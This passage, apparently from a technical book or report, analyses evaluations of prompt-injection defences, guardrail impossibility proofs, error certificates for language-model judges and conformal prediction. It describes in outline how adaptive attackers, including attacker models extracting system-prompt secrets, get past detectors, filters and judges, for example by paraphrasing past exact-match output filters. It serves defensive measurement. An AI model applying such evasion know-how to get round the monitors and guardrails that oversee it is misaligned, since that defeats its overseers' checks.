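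### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

Zhan and colleagues (2025) had already found the same weakness in defences for agents. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they tested eight published defences with optimisation-based attacks adapted to them. According to Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, the attacks got past all eight with success rates above 50 percent.

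The 2026 comparisons had mixed results, which a headline figure can hide. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied deceptive pop-ups on web pages. They built 180 attack pages for each of two types of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. Their adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but could not see the defence's internal values, and it had at most ten rounds to revise a page. They then ran the chosen page three more times. Their attack success rate therefore measures how well a finished attack works when reused, which is what matters for the failure-set argument.

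The adaptive pages succeeded about 92 percent of the time on both types of agent, averaged over the defences. The unrevised pages already averaged 81 percent on agents with the list and 78 percent on agents without it. Most of the defences failed even against the unrevised pages. Adapting the pages made a large difference mainly against the few defences that had looked effective, such as SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots.

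*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the worst fixed attack with the worst adaptive attack for each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate across defences rose from 21.7 percent for fixed attacks to 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. But the paper tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so some of the rise may come from the choice of cases.

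*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) is the exception in the table below. It tested Progent, a defence that operates outside the model, and found that the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one.

| Source | Defence | Success rate, fixed attacks | Success rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
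| Zhang and colleagues | SnapGuard, agent with list | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SnapGuard, screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average of 11, agent with list | 81.4% | 92.0% |
| He and colleagues | Average, one model | 21.7% | 41.8% (different cases) |
| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* | Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA, which trains an agent to check whether its next action serves the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, with average success rates of 2.92 and 3.75 percent on two models. Those averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials, which would fit six attacks on 40 cases each. If an attack failed in all 40 cases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate would still be 7.2 percent, and that limit would apply only to that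 attack.

### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) let an adaptive attacker run for much longer. They hid three secrets in a model's instructions and tried to extract them under nine configurations, including one with no defence. The attacker was another language model. In each round it sent ten messages, saw the responses, and rewrote the messages that had come closest to succeeding. It posed as the user, so these were direct attacks rather than prompt injection.

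Defences that looked good in short campaigns failed in long ones. One of them repeats the security rules at both ends of the model's instructions. In a campaign of 25 rounds, 1 of 250 attacks leaked a fragment of the instructions, and the rest leaked nothing. If the attacks had been independent draws from one distribution, the 95 percent upper limit on the leak rate would be 1.9 percent. In a campaign of 277 rounds, the rate was 3.8 percent, and the last round exposed nearly everything. The limit failed because the attacker learned during the campaign, so its later messages came from a different distribution than its early ones.

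The other defences that relied on the model or on screening its input broke after 39 to 247 rounds. In each case, the scores stayed near zero for long stretches and then jumped, so a tester watching them would have had little warning.

Only output filtering survived, alone or combined with the other defences. Ordinary program code compared each response with the protected text and blocked any response that contained part of it. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If we treat the attacks as independent, the 95 percent upper limit is 0.02 percent. (They give 15,000 as the total for six campaigns of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. The smaller number matches the three campaigns against the filter alone.)

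But each round built on the one before, so it is safer to count campaigns than rounds. Zero successes in three campaigns gives an upper limit of 63 percent on the share of such campaigns that would succeed, which is a very weak guarantee.

A more basic problem with the zero is that the filter and the program that scored the responses both searched for the secrets by exact text matching. The filter was therefore built to block any response that the scorer would have counted as a leak. If the model had disclosed a secret in paraphrased or encoded form, neither program would have detected it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Their result therefore holds for an attacker built on Gemini 2.5 Pro who sends one message at a time, never sees the filter's code, stops after 500 rounds, and needs the secret word for word. Real attackers don't need the exact wording. Most of the researchers work for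 Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

The filter still has an advantage that the 15,000 attacks don't measure. The same code checks whatever an attacker persuades the model to write. An engineer can read that code to confirm that it blocks exact copies, without sampling any attacks. Some guarantees that account for an attacker start from this kind of check.

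### What success and failure prove

Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the set of all attackers that the threat model allows with a budget of $B$, and let $R_a$ be the success rate of attacker $a$. The worst-case risk is

$$V(B)=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}_B}R_a ,$$

the highest rate that any of these attackers can reach, or at least come arbitrarily close to. Since $V(B)\ge R_a$ for every $a$, a successful test gives a lower bound on the worst case. Munirathinam, for example, tested a detector that caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks. An attacker who knew its matching rules got all 20 past it. If the 20 attacks are independent draws, the 95 percent lower limit on this attacker's success rate is $0.05^{1/20}$, or 86 percent, and the worst case can only be higher.

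An unsuccessful test gives an upper limit on $R_a$ for the attacker who took part, but not on $V(B)$, because a better attacker may exist. Running the same attacker on more tasks makes the estimate of $R_a$ more precise without bringing it closer to $V(B)$. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

In the Progent test, for example, an attacker who knows the defence can always send the standard attack, which succeeded 4.2 percent of the time. The adaptive attack's 2.6 percent therefore cannot be the worst case, unless the difference is due to chance. According to the paper, the low figure "may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense". In the workplace-software tasks, the attack never succeeded even without Progent, so its failure with Progent is not evidence that the defence worked.

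*RAISED* (2026) presents another defence. Its developers tried an adaptive attack program that learns from its successes, but for most combinations of model and defence the program had no successes to learn from. Instead of reporting this as a success rate of zero, they wrote that a failed run of this kind "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to attacks written without reference to the defended model.

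Test results also depend on which part of a system the attacker adapted to. Munirathinam made 20 attacks that all evaded one detector, and a combination of several detectors then caught all 20. This puts an upper limit of 14 percent on how often such attacks get past the combination. But nobody had designed them to evade the combination, so they are only a static test set for it.

### Attackers with limited budgets

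Real attackers may be weaker than these. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. A criminal who wants one fraudulent payment of $1,000 will not spend $10,000 to get it. Many attackers also get less feedback than the researchers' programs did. OpenAI's automated attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, and OpenAI counts on this advantage to find attacks before criminals do. Someone who sends a fraudulent invoice may learn only whether the money arrives, and the targeted company may become suspicious after fifty strange invoices.

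I think the reply is correct but incomplete, because an attacker can get around some of these limits by practising on another agent, which requires no access to the target and allows unlimited tries. Zhang and colleagues revised pages against one model, then tried them unchanged on two others. Average success rates ranged from 84 to 95 percent. The defences they tested were mostly weak even against unrevised pages, so attacks may transfer less well between strong defences.

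A tester can account for the attacker's budget by reporting the attack success rate at a stated budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) does this for several models. The most robust was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026. With the same model as the attacker, 13 percent of attacks succeeded when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 34 percent succeeded at the largest budget tested.

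These two numbers are more useful to a buyer than a verdict of "robust" or "broken". If each scenario has a 13 percent chance of yielding a working attack, and the attacker moves to a new one after 150 unsuccessful queries, the first success takes fewer than 1,200 queries on average. A company can compare that with the number of attempts it would allow before blocking a sender.

Besides the number of queries, a statement of the budget should include the attacker's model, what the attacker knows about the defence, what feedback it gets, and what it carries over from previous targets. The same paper reports that stronger attacking models lower the defenders' resistance, so a rate at 150 queries applies to a particular attacker and will go out of date as models improve. It also reports that attackers benefit from a shared record of strategies that worked on earlier scenarios. An attacker with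 such a record benefits from earlier queries that its own budget of 150 doesn't count.

Even then, the result is the success rate of one attacker at that budget, and $V(B)$ may be higher.

### Whether every set of guardrails can be defeated

We would not need to search for failures if we could prove that a system's failure set was empty. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that this cannot be done for AI guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable prompts. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev is a NIST scientist, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

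The proof uses a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin developed. It has four steps:

1. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many prompts in $\Gamma$.
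3. Suppose a checking program could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. We could then write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs, stops at the first pair that the checker accepts, and outputs that prompt. This program has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and a fixed set of instructions. For large $n$, it is much shorter than $n$ bits.
4. A short program would then output a prompt that, according to the checker, no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

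The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or gets past the guardrails. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy", but does not derive this claim. Every prompt in the proof comes from $\Gamma$, so the policy already blocks it.

The step from the theorem to Vassilev's conclusion needs an argument, because the theorem also holds for a guardrail that blocks every prompt, and no prompt can evade that guardrail. Such a guardrail is useless, which suggests that a proof of the conclusion would have to assume that the guardrail lets useful prompts through.

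The paper's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and in principle a finite list could classify them all correctly. Vassilev points out that Earth does not have enough resources to test every one. This practical limit is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever compile the list, but it does not depend on Gödel.

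Two other papers prove limits on guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run, and these limits do take usefulness into account. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a program that searches for the solution to a puzzle and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no general method can establish this for every puzzle. So a rulebook that approves programs only on machine-checkable evidence must either fail to approve some safe programs or approve some unsafe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

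Both results allow a guardrail to block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones. In practice, such false alarms can be common. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their own attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell from about 90 percent to zero. On pages with harmless pop-ups, false alarms rose from 1 percent to 39 percent for one type of agent and 77 percent for the other.

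None of these theorems gives the probability of a failure. A non-empty failure set can have a probability of one in a thousand or one in $10^{30}$ under $D$. Pérez-Acle says that his results provide no probability of harm, and his simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

The theorems also don't establish how hard it is to find a member of the failure set. For any message encrypted with a 128-bit key, a key that unlocks it exists. People still rely on encryption because finding that key by blind guessing would take about $10^{38}$ tries on average, and a well-designed cipher gives no hint that one wrong key is closer than another. Nasr and colleagues draw the same distinction when they contrast cryptographic difficulty with a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. The problem with present defences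 for language models is that researchers keep finding members of the failure set with modest resources. This is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from any incompleteness theorem.

Vassilev accepts that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding exploits. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly, with the aim that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". OpenAI had reached much the same position in December 2025 without a theorem. In a post on its Atlas browser agent, it compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people, said that the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", and set the goal of raising the cost of exploitation. When its automated attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and updates the surrounding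 safeguards.

If an attack costs $c$ to find, earns $v$ each time it succeeds, and succeeds $m$ times before the developer blocks it, the attacker makes a profit when $mv>c$. An attack that costs $10,000 to find and earns $1,000 per success must succeed more than ten times to be profitable. Making attacks harder to find raises $c$, and blocking them sooner reduces $m$, so a defence can deter criminals even though some attacks still work. It would not deter an attacker who values one success at more than $c$. A buyer needs an estimate of $c$ to apply this to a real product, and neither NIST's announcement nor OpenAI's post provides one.

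## Bounding the error of a filter or judge chosen with data

The limits calculated so far apply to a system finished before the test, but developers also use data to choose between systems. A company choosing a filter to screen messages for its mail assistant might try many candidates on past messages and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. That filter will usually do worse on new messages than it did on the past ones, even if both come from the same distribution.

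### The best of 1,000 useless filters

Suppose 1,000 filters each label prompts as "attack" or "harmless" by tossing a coin, and a tester tries them all on 100 prompts. Any one filter has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of getting 66 or more right. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 59 percent, and the best score averages about 66. On the next 100 prompts, the top-scoring filter will get about 50 right, like all the others.

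If the tester applied the Clopper-Pearson method to the winner's 34 errors, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate would be 43 percent, although the true rate is 50 percent. The method works only for a filter that the tester chose before seeing the scores. The simplest remedy is to run the winner on fresh prompts and calculate the limit from those alone. Labelled attacks are often too scarce for this, but a PAC bound lets a developer use the same data to choose a filter and bound its error.

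### A bound for a finite list of rules

Let $\mathcal H$ be a finite list of rules, such as all the candidate filters, that the developer fixes before drawing the sample. For each rule $h$, let $R_D(h)$ be its error rate under $D$ and $\widehat R_S(h)$ its error rate on the $n$ sampled examples. The proof has five steps:

1. Take one rule $h$, and let $L_i$ be 1 if it errs on example $i$ and 0 if it does not. The mean of each $L_i$ is $R_D(h)$. **This line uses the common distribution:** it is true only if every example comes from $D$.
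2. For any $t>0$, Markov's inequality gives
$$\Pr\big[R_D(h)-\widehat R_S(h)\ge\varepsilon\big]\ \le\ e^{-tn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{t(R_D(h)-L_i)}\Big]\ =\ e^{-tn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[e^{t(R_D(h)-L_i)}\big].$$
**The equality uses independence:** the expectation of a product equals the product of the expectations when the examples are independent.
3. Each expectation on the right is at most $e^{t^2/8}$, because $L_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Choosing $t=4\varepsilon$ makes the whole expression at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This result is Hoeffding's inequality.
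4. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. So the probability that any rule in $\mathcal H$ has a true error rate $\varepsilon$ or more above its observed one is at most $|\mathcal H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The rules may be near-copies of each other, but the list must not depend on the sample.
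5. Setting this probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with confidence $1-\delta$, every rule in $\mathcal H$ satisfies
$$R_D(h)\ \le\ \widehat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The bound holds for all the rules at once, so it holds for the one the developer picks, whatever the reason. For the 1,000 coin-tossing filters and 100 prompts, the added term is 22 percentage points. Adding it to the winning filter's measured error of 34 percent gives an upper limit of 56 percent, which is above the true error of 50 percent.

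The number of rules has little effect on the bound because only its logarithm enters the added term. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, that term is 1.2 points for a single rule and 2.9 points for a million. Dependence between examples can increase it far more. If the 10,000 examples are 100 variants of each of 100 templates, the proof works with templates as the independent units, since a rule's average error on one template also lies between 0 and 1. Then $n$ is 100, and the added term for a million rules is 29 points.

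The bound holds for every $D$, but $\mathcal H$ may contain no rule with a low error rate on $D$. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does well on every $D$. The bound applies only to future inputs from the same $D$, although some extensions allow for a limited shift by adding a term.

### Charging for each bit

A bound based on counting the possible rules fails when the rule is a whole language model. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each is one of $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible models. The natural logarithm of that number, which enters the bound, is about 89 billion, too large for any available sample to offset.

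A refinement of step 4 gives the rules unequal shares of $\delta$. Before seeing the sample, the developer gives each rule a weight $P(h)$, with weights that sum to at most 1, and allows it an error probability of $\delta P(h)$. The term $\ln|\mathcal H|$ then becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$, so a rule with a large weight gets a tighter bound. One way to set the weights is to write each rule as a string of bits, using a code in which no string is the beginning of another. If $|h|$ is the length of the string for $h$, the weights $2^{-|h|}$ sum to at most 1, and

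$$R_D(h)\ \le\ \widehat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Each bit adds 0.69 to the numerator. A rule that takes few bits to describe and still fits the data gets a low limit.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a developer who ends up with a probability distribution $Q$ over rules instead of a single rule. The classic version limits the average error of a rule drawn from $Q$:

$$R_D(Q)\ \le\ \widehat R_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\big((2+\sqrt{2n})/\delta\big)}{2n}} .$$

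$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one rule $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$. $P$ is called the prior, but it need not express anyone's beliefs. The bound is valid for any $P$ chosen without looking at the sample, and a poor choice only makes it looser.

### A certificate for language-model judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply these bounds to judges, which are language models that classify text from users or other models as safe or unsafe. They adapt each of five published guardrail models, which were built for this kind of screening, to the labels of a particular dataset.

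The method works because Lamb and colleagues count only the bits needed to describe the adaptation. The guardrail model existed before they drew the sample, so they treat it as part of the code for reading descriptions, and it adds no bits. In LoRA-GT, the version that gave the lowest bounds, training changes only a few numbers per layer of the model. They round these numbers to a few bits each, compress them and count the length of the result. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which has 32 layers, the smallest adaptation takes 64 bits plus 16 for a shared scale. They then measure the judge's error on the same examples they trained it on and calculate the bound.

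In the description-length formula above, 80 bits add about 19 points to the error limit with 792 examples and 1 point with 300,567. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adjusts far more numbers, needed at least 800,000 bits, which would add 96 points even with the larger sample. The certificates for LoRA were useless in every case. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter PAC-Bayes bound than the two given here, which lowers the limits by about 1.5 points on average.

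The table gives the range across the five LoRA-GT judges on each dataset, at 95 percent confidence. The last column shows the error on separate test data, which the certificate does not use.

| Dataset | Source of the judged responses | Examples | Certified limit on error | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Ten open-weight models | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | None (user prompts only) | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
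| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

The certified limits are close to the measured errors on BeaverTails but 19 to 24 points higher on Egida, where they establish little more than that the judges are more accurate than random guessing.

A plain held-out test can give a tighter error bound than the certificate. The judge built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard made 34 errors on Egida's 196 test cases. Those cases alone give a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of about 22 percent on the error rate, while the certificate from the 792 training cases gives 36 percent. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison, held-out limits became tighter once they set aside about 10 percent of the training data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and 1 percent on Aegis. The certificate therefore mainly helps developers who cannot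 spare a tenth of their labelled examples.

On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA judges, but the LoRA judges had no useful certificate. A developer who requires a certificate of this kind therefore has to deploy the less accurate judge.

The certificate bounds the overall error rate, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of cases is unsafe, an overall error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon/\pi$. With a limit of 17 percent and half the cases unsafe, the judge could miss up to 34 percent of the unsafe cases. If only one case in ten is unsafe, a judge that labels every case safe has an error rate of 10 percent and still meets the 17 percent limit.

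### What has to stay the same after certification

Lamb and colleagues state that four things must stay fixed between certification and use: the weights of the model that writes the responses, its decoding procedure (how it picks each word), its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of user prompts. A company needs a new certificate if any of these changes. If the judge is unchanged, recertifying takes one run over a labelled sample from the new distribution, which needs little compute but requires someone to label the sample.

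The Egida certificate covers only a mixture of ten models, and Lamb and colleagues point out that it does not transfer to any one of them. If each model wrote a tenth of the responses, a 36 percent limit on the judge's error rate would allow it to be wrong about every response from three of the ten. The certificate would still be valid, but the judge would be useless to a company that uses one of those three models.

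The proof also requires the guardrail model to be independent of the certification sample. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their datasets being in the models' training data. But BeaverTails appeared in 2023 and Qwen3Guard in 2025, so Qwen3Guard's developers could have trained on BeaverTails. If they did, the model already contained information about the sample before certification began, and the certificate does not account for it. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the training data.

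Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, and Lamb and colleagues correctly observe that the i.i.d. condition puts no restriction on what the distribution contains. The certificate therefore covers jailbreaks freshly drawn from the same collection, which will fool the judge no more often than the limit allows. But it holds only if the prompt distribution, among other things, stays fixed, and an adaptive attacker changes that distribution. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were also trying to defeat only the models that write the responses. An attacker who faces a monitored system has to defeat the judge as well, and a sample of attacks on the models alone contains little information about how hard that is.

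### Reusing a test set

The PAC proof assumes that the developer fixes the list of rules in advance. If the developer keeps adjusting a filter based on its scores on the same examples, the fifth version depends on the sample through the first four scores, so step 4 of the proof no longer holds. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) makes this point about machine-learning competitions, in which participants submit many entries and see each one's score on a public leaderboard.

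Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to repair the proof by counting the feedback histories the developer could have seen. If all the feedback so far fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ histories, and each leads the developer to one next filter. We can list every possible next filter before drawing the sample and apply the union bound to the list. The table shows the result for 100 filters tried on 10,000 test examples, at 95 percent confidence.

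| What the developer learns after each test | Term added to the observed error |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end (100 filters fixed in advance) | 1.9 points |
| Whether the filter beat the best so far, with at most five improvements | 3.5 points |
| Whether the filter beat the best so far | 6.0 points |
| The exact score | 21 points |

These are worst-case limits, and most developers will not overfit by 21 points, but an experiment by Dwork and colleagues shows that substantial overfitting is possible. An analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50 percent on new data. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63 percent on the held-out set because it added up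 the attributes' slight chance correlations with the held-out labels.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When the analyst submits a classifier, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training data and the held-out data. If the two accuracies are close, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy plus random noise. The threshold is also noisy, and together the two sources of noise limit how much the analyst can learn about any one example. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 percent, although with a looser setting than the proof requires. The guarantee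 still assumes i.i.d. data.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a simpler method, publishes a new score only if an entry beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its worst-case error grows only with the cube root of $\log k$ for $k$ entries. Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that makes the error grow like $\sqrt{k}$ on a leaderboard that publishes every score precisely. The attacker submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score above half, and submits their majority vote. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels, the final entry would score about 61 percent on the leaderboard and 50 percent on any other data.

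The Ladder's protection depends on knowing who is submitting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

Honest participants seem to do much less harm. Blum and Hardt recalculated the leaderboard for a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable entries from 200 teams. The public scores differed from the scores on separate hidden data by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the test set only to check whether their latest entry is clearly better are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

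### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, much longer than the months a competition lasts. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for overfitting from this reuse. They collected new images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percent for a broad range of models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they did the same with the larger ImageNet collection and also found a significant drop.

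*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* attributes the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images in the new test sets. The results do not fit the other obvious explanation, that researchers had overfitted to the old test sets by reusing them. Years of selection on the old images had produced the models with the highest scores, so overfitting should have made those models lose the most. Instead, the order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one.

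I find this result more troubling for guarantees than overfitting would have been, because a tester can prevent overfitting by restricting feedback or drawing fresh data. The researchers had the original instructions and tried to sample from the same distribution, but still ended up with a different one. CIFAR-10's original test set has 10,000 images, so the PAC bound for a million rules would have added 2.9 points to the measured error, which is less than the smallest drop in accuracy.

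### The same problem in safety benchmarks

Detectors of malicious prompts show a similar gap. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 examples from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. He measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. The AUC was 0.996 when he trained and tested on different examples from the same datasets. It was 0.912 when he tested on a dataset left out of training, repeating this for each dataset in turn. The share of pairs that the classifier ranked wrongly therefore rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

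Fomin traces much of the gap to shortcuts. Six of his datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with up to 96.6 percent accuracy. Several standard methods for making classifiers transfer better did not close the gap.

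This can happen even if nobody reuses a test set. The classifier scored 0.997 on the official test examples that Fomin used, which were new to it. An error bound calculated from those examples would be correct for that mixture of datasets. A company that expects attacks from a source outside the mixture should use the number of datasets, rather than the number of prompts, as its sample size. Fomin has 17 datasets after merging two related collections. Even if they were independent draws from some population of sources, Hoeffding's inequality with $n=17$ would add 30 percentage points to the measured error for a single rule fixed in advance.

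AUC also doesn't measure whether the single threshold a deployed filter uses to block messages still works on new data. A filter may still rank new attacks above harmless messages while giving both lower scores than before, so that most attacks fall below the old threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests prompt-injection detectors on shifted data, describes an evaluation called Gate AI that checks for this. Gate AI removes duplicates across datasets, sets a single threshold at a low false-alarm rate, and applies it to datasets left out of training.

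The bit-counting argument assumes that a developer learns about the test set only through scores. If a public safety benchmark's prompts are on the internet, a developer can also read them or train on them, deliberately or not, and there is no useful limit on the number of bits the developer learns.

A result in Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, may reflect this. Of ten guardrail models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, one of the five that Lamb and colleagues adapted, had the highest overall accuracy. It classified 91.0 percent of public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Young suggests that the model's training data may have included the public prompts.

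The comparison cannot establish this. The new prompts may have been harder, since they used different tactics, such as presenting a harmful request as business or academic research. The new set also had a smaller share of harmless prompts (10 of 145, compared with 500 of 1,300 in the public set), so a model that lets too much through would do worse on it even without contamination. One of the other models, Granite Guardian 3.2, lost only 6.5 points. Separating the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty would require writing new prompts of the same kinds as the public ones, using the same procedures, as Recht and colleagues did with images.

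## Calibrating with conformal prediction and finding where it fails

A mail filter usually blocks messages whose score passes a fixed threshold, which its developer has to choose. Conformal prediction derives the threshold from examples and guarantees the coverage the developer chose, such as 90 percent. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

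### The 90th smallest of 99 scores

Suppose the filter's model gives each message a probability of being an attack and a probability of being harmless. Split conformal prediction, the version that developers use most, turns these probabilities into sets of labels:

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when answer $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to $y$.
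2. Take $n$ calibration examples with known correct answers, which played no part in building the model or choosing the score. Calculate the score of the correct answer for each, and call these scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$.
3. Sort the scores and let the threshold $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where
$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$
Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
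4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is $100\times0.9=90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.58, the filter keeps every label with a probability of at least 42 percent. If the model gives "attack" a probability of 90 percent, the message gets only that label. If the two labels have probabilities of 55 and 45 percent, the message gets both, and the company can have a person review it.

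If there are too few calibration examples, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the method has to keep every possible answer. Avoiding this takes at least 9 examples for a 90 percent guarantee, 99 for a 99 percent guarantee, and 999 for a 99.9 percent guarantee.

### Why the threshold works

Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the correct answer for the new input. Assume for simplicity that no two scores tie. The proof ranks this score among the others:

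1. The set contains the correct answer exactly when $S_{n+1}\le\hat q$, which means that $S_{n+1}$ is no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration score.
2. This happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores, counting itself.
3. **This step uses exchangeability:** if the $n+1$ examples are exchangeable, so are their scores, and $S_{n+1}$ has the same probability, $1/(n+1)$, of taking each rank.
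4. The probability that its rank is at most $k$ is therefore $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ because of how we chose $k$.

With 99 calibration examples and no ties, the coverage is exactly 90/100. Ties can only raise it. The mail tester's figure of 1/301 came from the same reasoning.

The proof does not require a good model. A model that outputs a uniformly random attack probability also reaches 90 percent coverage, but only by returning both labels for about 80 percent of messages.

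The proof assumes that the same score function applies to all $n+1$ examples and that the developer chose it without looking at the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise in which a developer violates the second assumption by keeping whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration examples, then using the same examples to set its threshold. The guarantee no longer holds, even if the data are exchangeable, because the developer picked the model partly for its low scores on those examples.

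### Averaging over calibration samples

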